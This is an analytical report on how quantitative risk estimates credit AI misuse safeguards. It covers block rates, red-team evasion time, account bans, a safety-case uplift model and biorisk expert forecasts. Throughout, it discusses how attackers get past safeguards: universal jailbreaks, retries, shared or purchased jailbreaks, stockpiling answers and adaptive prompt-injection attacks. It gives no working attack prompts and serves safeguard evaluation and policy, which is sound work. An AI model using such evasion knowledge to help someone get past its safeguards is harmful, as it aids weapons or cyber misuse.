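# How much credit AI misuse safeguards get in quantitative risk estimates

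## What it means to credit a safeguard in a risk estimate

People can use general-purpose AI models to do harm, for instance to break into a company's network or get help making a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models therefore put safeguards around them. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to decline harmful requests or checking the identity of its users. Anyone estimating how much harm a model could lead to after release has to decide how well these safeguards work. In a quantitative estimate, credit is the number that represents this decision.

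In a risk estimate, a safeguard's credit is the share of the unmitigated risk that analysts assume it removes. The unmitigated risk is the risk a model would add if its developer deployed it without safeguards, and the residual risk is what remains after the credit is applied. Developers and regulators compare the residual risk with a threshold, above which they say a model should not be used.

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A model whose capabilities alone would put it over a threshold can therefore still be released if its developer can claim enough credit for its safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that the companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that outsiders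 had trouble verifying whether a model had crossed one.

### The basic estimate

Most quantitative estimates of misuse start from one multiplication:

risk per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues apply it to each way of causing harm separately and add up the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each launches in a year. The chance of success is usually a product as well. An attack consists of steps, each with its own probability given that the earlier ones worked, and if every step is necessary, the probabilities multiply. If an attacker could complete a step by any of several routes, the step's probability is the chance that at least one of them works, so a safeguard that blocks a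 model's help with one route does little if the model still helps with another.

An AI model adds risk by raising some of these terms. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from using the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a certain attack, and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success without the model and a 3 in 2,000 chance with it. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.005 to 0.015 a year, so the model adds roughly a 1 in 100 chance of one more successful attack each year. Multiplying the increase by the deaths or financial loss per successful attack gives the expected harm the model adds.

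A model may also draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, or make each success more damaging. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and found that all the factors contributed to the added risk, with no single one playing the key role. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but if the pattern holds, a safeguard that acts on only one factor leaves part of the added risk in place.

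### What happens to a harmful request

Access controls determine whether a person who wants help with a weapon can send a model requests at all. A developer can publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which anyone can then copy and run, sell access to the public over the internet, restrict access to approved customers, or keep the model in-house. The developer may also set stricter controls on the model's most dangerous capabilities than on ordinary use.

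Next, the developer vets accounts by checking who users are before or during access and banning those who misuse the model. When a user sends a request, a misuse classifier, which is a separate automated system, may block it. If the request gets through, the model itself may decline it because of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down such requests. If the model answers anyway, a second classifier can block the answer before the user sees it.

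*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who connects these parts. The classifiers log every blocked request. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the model and the classifiers on newly found weaknesses. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this kind of retraining a maintenance safeguard, meaning one that keeps the others effective as new attacks appear.

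Refusal training and classifiers should lower the chance of success, since an attacker who gets no useful answer is back to what they could do without the model. Access controls and account vetting should lower the number of attempts in which the attacker has the model's help. Vetting does this by keeping some people out and deterring others, and a ban in the middle of an attack may also reduce its chance of success. Hardly any of these measures reduces harm per success. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, lists limits on who can use a model, and guardrails on its behaviour, as ways of reducing the severity of consequences. But in the formula above they belong mostly with attempts and chance of success, because an attacker who gets past them can do as much damage as before. Clymer and colleagues assign the reduction of harm to measures outside the model,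 such as hardening critical infrastructure.

Some measures change the unmitigated risk itself. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this under "capability limitation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). If an evaluator has already tested the filtered model and found it less capable, crediting the filtering as a safeguard would count the same reduction twice.

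### How much credit a threshold requires

If a safeguard removes a share of the risk equal to its credit, the rest remains:

residual risk = unmitigated risk × (1 − credit)

The residual risk has to be no higher than the threshold. Setting the two equal and solving for credit gives the least credit that will do:

required credit = 1 − threshold ÷ unmitigated risk

With an unmitigated risk of 1 in 100 a year and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the required credit is 1 − 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or 99%. The safeguards may let through only one hundredth of the risk. For the same threshold, other starting points need more or less:

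| Unmitigated risk per year | Required credit | Share of the risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 or lower | none | all |

In the last row the developer needs no credit, because the model is too weak to cross the threshold even without safeguards. In the rows above it, small errors in credit become large errors in risk. If the safeguards in the second row remove 98% of the risk, the residual risk is twice the threshold, and if they remove 90%, it is ten times the threshold. Removing 90% of the risk leaves ten times as much as removing 99%, although the two figures may look close as measurements of a safeguard.

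Anterola and colleagues estimated that the most capable model of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyber attacks if anyone could use it through a public interface. They used a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53, a state law on AI safety. For the added harm to stay below that level, effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access, which is a required credit of 98.5%. With a $500 million reference level, exposure would have to fall to about 0.74%.

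The $68 billion scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the required credit rises from about 93% to about 99%. The law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is the total for a year of mostly small ones. The calculation also starts from public access with the developer's protections in place, so the credit would have to be higher if measured against a model with no safeguards. Anterola and colleagues treat their percentages as targets for an auditor to check and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets them.

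### Why a block rate is not yet a risk reduction

The most common evidence about a safeguard is its block rate, the share of harmful test prompts it stops. Block rate and credit measure different things, and either can be much higher than the other, so a 99% block rate doesn't by itself justify 99% credit.

A test set may not resemble what an attacker would ask. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the biosecurity organisation's benchmark for how well models refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering safe ones. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but to support credit, its prompts would also have to cover the requests that matter in a real attack. Clymer and colleagues think this is hard to achieve where there are many routes to the same harm. They suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy or especially close to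 innocent uses, reasoning that a person who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest. A developer would still need evidence that this inference holds.

Attackers also retry. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, reports that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would mean that the safeguards blocked about 93% of individual attempts. Under the same assumption, a person who tries a hundred times against a safeguard with a 99% block rate has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

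How serious this is depends on how many answers the attack needs. If one is enough, the attacker's chance of success is 63%. If the attacker needs twenty different answers, with up to a hundred separate tries at each, the chance of getting all twenty is about 1 in 9,000, even though the block rate on a single prompt is the same. Clymer and colleagues accordingly warn that their own way of arguing for a safeguard is difficult to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. Account bans also reduce the chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If the attacker needs one answer and is banned after five blocked requests with no way back in, the 63% falls to about 5%.

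The weak point in these calculations is the assumption of independence. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who has found one does not have to get past the safeguards separately for each of the other nineteen answers. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. People can also share them, so the skill needed to find one is a poor guide to the skill needed to use it.

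### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes approach based on how the safeguard responds. Developers can tune a safeguard until it does well on any fixed set, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it stops other attacks.

The gap can be large in the neighbouring field of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested the same defences against fixed, ready-made attacks and against adaptive attacks, which were optimised to defeat each defence. The defences that looked strongest had low failure rates against the fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each model, all drawn from cases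 already known to be vulnerable, and the paper reported results for the best-performing attack. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to the average failure rate, but it is better evidence that a ranking based on fixed attacks can mislead a developer who is choosing a defence.

In tests of misuse safeguards, the closest equivalent to an adaptive attacker is a red team, people engaged to attack a system in order to measure its safeguards. Red-team results are often given as the effort needed to get past the safeguards instead of a percentage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that experts needed 40 times longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. This is real progress on certain kinds of request, but it becomes credit in a risk estimate only with a further assumption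 about how long actual attackers would persist. Clymer and colleagues supply that assumption through a separate model of evasion effort.

### Measured, judged and implied credit

The credit in a published estimate may come from measurement, from expert judgement, or from nobody having written it down at all.

Measured credit is based on tests of the safeguard and an explicit inference from the results to a reduction in risk. It is rare for safeguards other than refusal training and classifiers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to measure to fill those gaps, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often attackers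 take over legitimate accounts. They suspect some of these figures may not be publicly available.

Judged credit is a number that experts or the modellers themselves consider reasonable. Anterola and colleagues say that the exposure multipliers they assign to each form of release are of this kind. Expert panels can do better than a single guess, but they agree more on some estimates than on others. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity specialists estimate the effect of AI on one type of attack, discuss their answers and estimate again. The specialists' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the attempts each would make, than for probabilities. The study covered uplift, not safeguards, but if the same holds for credit, judgement will be least reliable for access controls and account vetting, which mainly affect the number of attempts.

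When a developer doesn't state how much credit it gives its safeguards, the credit has to be inferred from its risk ratings. Suppose a developer reports that a model has dangerous capabilities, describes its safeguards, and rates the remaining risk "low". If "dangerous" means an unmitigated risk of 1 in 100 a year and "low" means less than 1 in 10,000, the rating implies a credit of more than 99%, even if nobody at the company has thought of it that way. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues translate words into numbers as the first step of their argument. Murray and colleagues point out that without the numbers, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether the reduction is sufficient.

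A single rating can also cover several deployments of one model that have different safeguards. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major configuration separately, since a rating that is right for the public product may be wrong for a version with looser restrictions for vetted researchers.

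## A model that turns the effort of evading safeguards into a risk estimate

The most explicit public method of turning a red team's effort into credit is the safety case that Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues published in May 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team included people from AISI, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and MATS (which trains AI safety researchers). AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the work as a way to decide what to measure about a safeguard and what result is good enough for a given level of risk.

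The method treats safeguards as delays. A novice who could otherwise get an answer in a minute must first spend hours or days finding a jailbreak, and some novices will give up before they have all the answers they need. A developer who knows how long evasion takes and how long people are willing to keep trying can calculate how many will give up. The paper's worked example is a novice trying to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

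Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues suggested a shorter method, multiplying risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model's capabilities. They left this factor out of their own estimates on the grounds that determined attackers could still jailbreak the best models, so those estimates give safeguards no credit. The safety case is a way to calculate such a factor from tests.

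### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

The hypothetical developer begins with a set of harmful requests, which should cover the stages of the work in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests would. Some real requests would be too dangerous to show a red team. The developer can substitute safer ones if it can justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

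The red team consists of contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and members of the public who take part in a bug bounty, a competition that pays for each success. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for showing higher risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of the red team should own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the model goes on sale. Red teamers can word requests as they like, use other AI models, spend a cash budget on jailbreaks and tackle the requests in any order. Choosing the order makes the test harder on the safeguards than real misuse would be, because a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

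Red teamers submit what they have extracted, and a grader scores it from 0 to 1 according to how much of the unprotected model's help they have recovered. They don't know the correct answers in advance, but they can try again every five minutes and move on once the score is high enough. Clymer and colleagues also considered penalising wrong submissions, which would be more realistic because a novice who acts on a wrong answer loses time, and revealing the answers, which would make the red team's job easier and the estimate more conservative.

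The test produces a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled. The developer uses this curve to get E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. If every request needs a new jailbreak, the curve climbs steadily. If the red team finds a universal jailbreak, the curve jumps at the start and is nearly flat afterwards.

Real red-team programmes may record much less than this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a system of misuse classifiers with red teamers who had eight target questions and reported their own development time. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of one from an unprotected model, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. These rules are well suited to finding universal jailbreaks, but to estimate E(100) from the results, a developer would have to assume that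 an attack that works on six questions would also work on a hundred, and that red teamers report their hours accurately.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of computing power. It uses the classical idea of a work factor, the computation needed to break a system whose design the attacker knows. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first jailbreak within a fixed budget, on the grounds that success rates don't measure the effort an attack takes. To use either kind of result in the safety case, a developer would still have to convert it into days of a novice's time.

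### Testing account bans separately

The main evaluation covers refusal training, classifiers and retraining, but not account bans. A second evaluation, with its own red team, estimates how much time bans add for an attacker. AISI explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests components separately and combines the results into one estimate of how much they slow an attacker down.

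If the system bans an attacker four times before they get a hundred answers, and each replacement account takes three days to get, bans add 12 days to E(100). That total is too high if the attacker can look for a jailbreak while waiting for a new account, and too low if losing accounts also slows the search by giving the attacker fewer chances to see how the safeguards respond.

Red teams also have to obey the law, so experts adjust the ban estimate for illegal methods that the testers could not try. For attackers willing to use such methods, the estimate rests mostly on the experts' judgement, which outsiders can't easily check because there is little public evidence on real account vetting.

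The developer also has to retrain the safeguards more often during the test than in deployment. In deployment they are retrained daily, so a novice who finds a universal jailbreak may have time to use only a few answers before it stops working, whereas a red teamer could get through the whole request set in a day. The experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, so in the test the developer retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Where jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make variants of each one and give them to different red teamers to get more evidence about how well retraining works.

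### From days of delay to credit

The developer now combines E(r) with six other inputs, none of which comes from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected attempts per year | Threat-model experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat-model experts |
| T | How long people are willing to spend on an attempt, as a distribution f(t) | Threat-model experts |
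| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days with no AI assistant | Threat-model experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant | The same experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to an unprotected assistant | The same experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Safeguard evaluation |

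T is a willingness to pay, measured in time. The chance of success with a protected assistant, p_post(t), follows from the other inputs:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Making r requests takes r/Q days on an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days, after which the attacker has the same chance of success as someone who never faced them. Three risks can then be calculated:

risk with no assistant = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

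risk with an unprotected assistant = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

risk with a protected assistant = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is the average chance of success across everyone who makes an attempt, given how long each is willing to spend. The residual risk is the protected risk minus the risk with no assistant, and the unmitigated risk is the unprotected risk minus the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues stop at the residual risk, but credit follows directly:

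credit = 1 − (protected − none) ÷ (unprotected − none)

The paper's equation for risk with no assistant uses p_pre where it should use p_none. This is almost certainly a typo, because the paper lists p_none as an input but never uses it in an equation. A developer who used the equation as printed would subtract the risk of an unprotected assistant from the risk of a protected one. The added risk would be zero if the safeguards did nothing and negative if they worked, so every model would pass every threshold.

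Since a and D multiply all three risks, they cancel out of the credit. They still affect whether the residual risk is under the threshold, and they are hard to estimate. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), another estimate of the risk from AI-assisted bioweapons, bases its yearly rate on the 30 mass murders in 2017. If the true number of attempts were a tenth of the estimated number, a required credit of 99% would fall to 90%.

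### A worked example

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so they need 20 days with an unprotected assistant. They succeed if and only if they get all the answers. Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. A constant share of those still trying then gives up each day, and the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30).

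With the unprotected assistant, a novice needs 20 days, and 51% of attempts last that long. If evading the safeguards takes 40 extra days, the novice needs 60, and only 14% of attempts last that long, so the safeguards remove about 74% of the risk. If evasion takes two extra days, 48% of attempts still last long enough, and the safeguards remove about 6% of the risk.

The 20 days of ordinary work drop out of the calculation, and the credit is simply 1 − e^(−E/30), where E is the extra time in days. Reversing the formula shows how much delay a given credit requires:

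| Credit | Extra days needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 |
| 74% | 40 |
| 90% | 69 |
| 99% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 207 |

Going from 90% to 99% takes as much additional delay as going from 0% to 90%. To reach 99%, the safeguards would have to delay a novice for four and a half months beyond the 20 days.

These figures depend heavily on how patient attackers are. With 40 days of extra delay, credit is 93% if people are willing to spend 15 days on average, and 49% if they are willing to spend 60. The spread around the average also matters. Suppose nine in ten attempters are willing to spend 10 days on average and the tenth 210. The overall mean is still 30 days, but credit for a delay of 138 days falls from 99% to 78%, so 22% of the unmitigated risk remains instead of 1%. The delay quickly discourages the casual majority, and the remaining risk comes from a few persistent people, about whom experts have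 the least data.

A similar problem affects the evasion time. If half of attackers need two days to evade the safeguards and half need 78, the average of 40 days would give a credit of 74%, but the correct credit is 50%. The paper defines E(r) as a random variable, which allows for such differences between attackers, but its equation for p_post uses E(r) as a single number. A developer should therefore run the calculation for each red teamer's curve and average the resulting risks, instead of averaging the times first.

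The example also assumes that nobody succeeds without the assistant. If a novice could do the work unaided in 100 days, the unprotected assistant would save 80 days, and the safeguards would get 79% credit if evasion took 40 days. If evasion took 80 days, the credit would reach 100%, because the assistant would no longer save any time. Beyond 80 days, the formula gives a negative added risk unless the developer adds a rule that people stop using an assistant that slows them down. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer hardly needs a quantitative model when evasion clearly takes longer than the time saved.

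### When the safeguards fail all at once

A credit calculated before release can become outdated overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by starting attempts at random dates during a deployment and making the safeguards stop working for everyone on a chosen day. People in the middle of an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone using an unprotected assistant.

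Before the failure, the yearly risk had settled below the threshold. Afterwards it rose quickly and settled at a higher level. In the simulated case, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

The developer's response rule depends on this lag. The developer tests the model before release, keeps a red team working throughout deployment, and promises that if the estimated risk will exceed the threshold, it will correct the problem within a month. It can improve the safeguards or, failing that, restrict access. Because the lag is three months, a one-month response leaves two months to spare. A developer that has published the model's weights can't make this promise, since it can no longer restrict access.

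Both periods are assumptions. Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, and the three months come from example parameters. In the worked example above, a novice who starts on the day the safeguards fail needs only 20 days, so attempts would succeed at the unprotected rate before the month ended. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

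The month for a response also starts only when the developer identifies the problem. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks, a three-month lag leaves about three weeks for a response that can take a month. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. If it did, risk would rise faster than in the simulation. But assuming that a jailbreak removes all protection for everyone at once is pessimistic, so it's unclear whether the simulation overestimates or underestimates risk overall.

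### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that they overstate the risk if anything. The assumptions are:

1. Novices cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
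3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and just take longer.
6. Novices seek a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The risk model holds the number of attempts fixed, but an AI model may lead more people to try. In the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, the number of attacks generally rose with AI, with the largest increases in phishing and data breaches. Most of those estimates came from language models standing in for experts, so they are weak evidence even for cyber attacks and provide little evidence about pathogens. Still, if an assistant doubled the number of attempts, an unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000 would become 2 in 1,000, and the credit safeguards would need to meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would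 rise from 90% to 95%. To be conservative, a developer can set the number of attempts at the level it expects after release.

The same assumption can also make the credit too low. If an unprotected model doubled the number of attempts and safeguards deterred all the extra ones, the credit for the 40-day delay in the worked example would be 87% instead of 74%.

The formula gives an expected harm, which is a sum of averages, so it doesn't change if the attempts are linked rather than independent, as long as each attempt's chance of success is right. Linked attempts do make successes cluster, so a calm year may precede a very bad one. The larger problem is that attackers share jailbreaks, which reduces the time later attackers need. In the worked example, if one attacker in ten can get a ready-made jailbreak in two days while the rest need 40, the safeguards' credit falls from 74% to 67%. If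 half can, it falls to 40%.

The safety case deals with this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web during deployment, so that E(r) falls when real attackers need less effort. This should work for jailbreaks sold publicly, but the red team may never see one that circulates in a closed group.

The model treats time as the only barrier to an attack. Anterola and colleagues note that biological attacks, unlike cyber attacks, have some stages with physical barriers that AI does less to remove. This does not by itself undermine the model. If laboratory problems stop nine in ten novices who have all the answers, unmitigated and residual risk both fall to a tenth and the credit stays the same. An assistant that makes a successful attack more destructive is harder to account for, because the model uses the same D with or without an assistant.

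Safeguards also burden attackers in ways other than taking up their time. Someone who fears arrest may stop after the first warning, however many days they had been willing to spend, and the model would then give the safeguards too little credit. The model may give them too much credit when the attacker has money but little time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars, and the right conversion from dollars to days depends on the attacker.

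The model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order, but real attackers can change what they ask for. They might skip the requests that the safeguards block most reliably and look for those answers in books, or ask another company's model with weaker safeguards. The effort of evasion is then the effort of the easiest route to the same help. Red teamers who choose their own order and use other AI models will find some of these routes, but only if the developer's scoring rewards them for it.

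The assumption that the novice gets a fixed number of answers a day affects credit for retraining the most. Suppose the 40 days of delay in the worked example come entirely from retraining, because the novice needs a new jailbreak for each of the 20 days of work and takes two days to find each one. A novice who finds one jailbreak and collects all 100 answers before the next retraining loses only two days, and the credit falls from 74% to 6%.

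Clymer and colleagues argue that novices can't put many answers to use in one day. Novices can save answers for later, but stockpiling is less useful when they can't foresee which problems will come up, so the true figure probably lies between the two figures. The developer could narrow the range by letting some red teamers stockpile and then testing how far novices get with only the answers collected on the first day.

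### Harms that need few answers

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution if a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that a developer who makes every input conservative may "cry wolf" and burden itself unnecessarily. In the worked example, the estimate is sensitive mainly to how long attackers will persist and whether they can stockpile answers, which testing the safeguards does not reveal.

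The method is least suitable for harms that need few answers. If five answers are enough and a jailbreak takes two days to find, the attack takes three days instead of one. The credit is still 6%, and retraining and bans have had little time to raise it. The attack is also shorter than the two weeks that the model requires for an attempt. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

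For such cases, AISI mentions two other ways to argue that a release is safe. A developer can show that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, so the developer needs no credit for them. Or developers and governments can make society more resilient to the harm, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the risk model, resilience lowers D or the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it can reduce the risk from people who have got past the safeguards.

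## The 2025 biorisk forecasts: safeguard credit set by expert judgement

Most inputs to the evasion-time calculation come from experts. Researchers can also skip the calculation and ask experts directly how much safeguards would lower the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The respondents then revised their forecasts under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) could do, and again under assumptions about measures to reduce the risk.

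The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, chose the generalists, known as superforecasters, for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Among the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

### The forecasts

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting lab experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.

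The questions about safeguards started from a different assumption, that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. With 50%, the median expert's forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed two further measures, one on AI models and one on companies that make DNA to order. The Forecasting Research Institute worded the measures in two ways in its summary, and the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* has a third, shorter version:

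| Source of the wording | Measure on AI models | Measure outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, key findings | "AI companies implementing anti-jailbreaking measures" | "a legal requirement for synthetic nucleic acid companies to conduct customer and order screening" |
| Summary, passage on mitigation | "frontier models were required to be proprietary (closed weights) and jailbreaking safeguards were instituted" | "major economies required synthetic nucleic acid companies to screen customers and orders" |
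| Abstract | "LLM safeguards" | "mandatory nucleic acid screening" |

The second wording is much more demanding than the other two because it requires that no frontier model's weights be published, which a single developer cannot ensure. Without that condition, anti-jailbreaking measures on one company's product would do little to stop someone who can download an equally capable model.

The screening requirement was also hypothetical. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that US screening was largely voluntary for decades and that federal guidance had no binding enforcement mechanism. The 0.4% forecast therefore applies to a world with new rules for both industries, so no AI company can credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

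### The credit implied by 0.4%

Without safeguards, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in this scenario (1.25% minus the 0.3% baseline). With both measures in place, it adds 0.1 points (0.4% minus 0.3%), so the implied credit is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 89%. Comparing 1.25% with 0.4% directly would give 68%, but that counts the risk that exists without AI as risk the safeguards failed to remove.

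The institute describes the measures as nearly cancelling out the added risk. But the remaining 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, is ten times the 1 in 10,000 threshold used earlier. Meeting that threshold would require a credit of 98.9%. For an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, an added risk of 1 in 1,000 means at least 100 additional expected deaths a year.

The 0.4% covers both measures together, so it doesn't tell us how to divide the 89% between them. Suppose the two work independently, so that the share of risk left over is the share that gets past the AI safeguards multiplied by the share that gets past DNA screening. The same forecast is then compatible with very different views of the AI safeguards:

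| Credit for DNA screening | Credit for AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 89% | 0% |

Screening would also make attacks without AI harder. If mandatory screening cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, the AI-related part of the 0.4% would be 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, and the combined credit on the added risk would fall to 79%.

The two measures may not be independent either. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists evading DNA screening among the ways a future AI system might help an attacker. If so, an attacker who gets past the AI safeguards also has a better chance of getting past the screening, so multiplying separately estimated credits would overstate the protection.

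### What a median hides

The error bars in the institute's chart of the capability forecasts are confidence intervals for the median. They show how precisely the median is estimated from 46 answers, not how much the experts disagree.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the institute in which estimates varied widely. It asked 77 people how likely a similar event was in 2028, an accidental or deliberate outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

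The baseline affects how much credit a developer needs. Suppose AI multiplies each forecaster's baseline by five, as it did for the median expert in the July study. With a baseline of 0.005%, the added risk would be 2 in 10,000, and the safeguards would need 50% credit to meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000. With a baseline of 1%, the added risk would be 4 in 100, and the safeguards would need 99.75% credit to meet the same threshold.

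Righetti's own estimate has a similarly wide range. He modelled "lone wolf" attacks, by individuals or very small groups, before any additional mitigations. He estimated that the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an additional ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped with planning. His 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the higher figure. These estimates support the July forecasts less strongly than they seem to, because Righetti co-authored that study and the institute helped to run a survey for his report.

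Medians can also hide disagreement about the safeguards themselves. Here are three invented experts who all accept a baseline of 0.3%, and whose median forecasts match the ones in the July study:

| | Forecast without safeguards | Forecast with safeguards | Implied credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Expert B | 2% | 0.4% | 94% |
| Expert C | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Median forecasts | 1.25% | 0.4% | 89% |
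| Mean forecasts | 1.25% | 0.65% | 63% |

Expert C thinks the safeguards don't reduce the risk, but the medians would be the same if C had forecast 0.4% with safeguards. Someone who gives the three experts equal weight should average their probabilities, which lowers the credit to 63%. For a threshold that requires 90% or 99% credit, the share of experts who think the safeguards will fail matters more than the median.

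Comparing groups adds only a little information. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the July study, but they had differed in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from biological causes than biorisk experts did. The exception was catastrophe from natural pathogens, for which the median was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among experts.

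### Assuming that safeguards are in place

The institute asked respondents how their forecasts would change if the measures were in place. Its summary describes the condition as companies having "instituted" jailbreaking safeguards, but does not specify how many hours of attack the safeguards must withstand. Respondents could have understood this in two ways.

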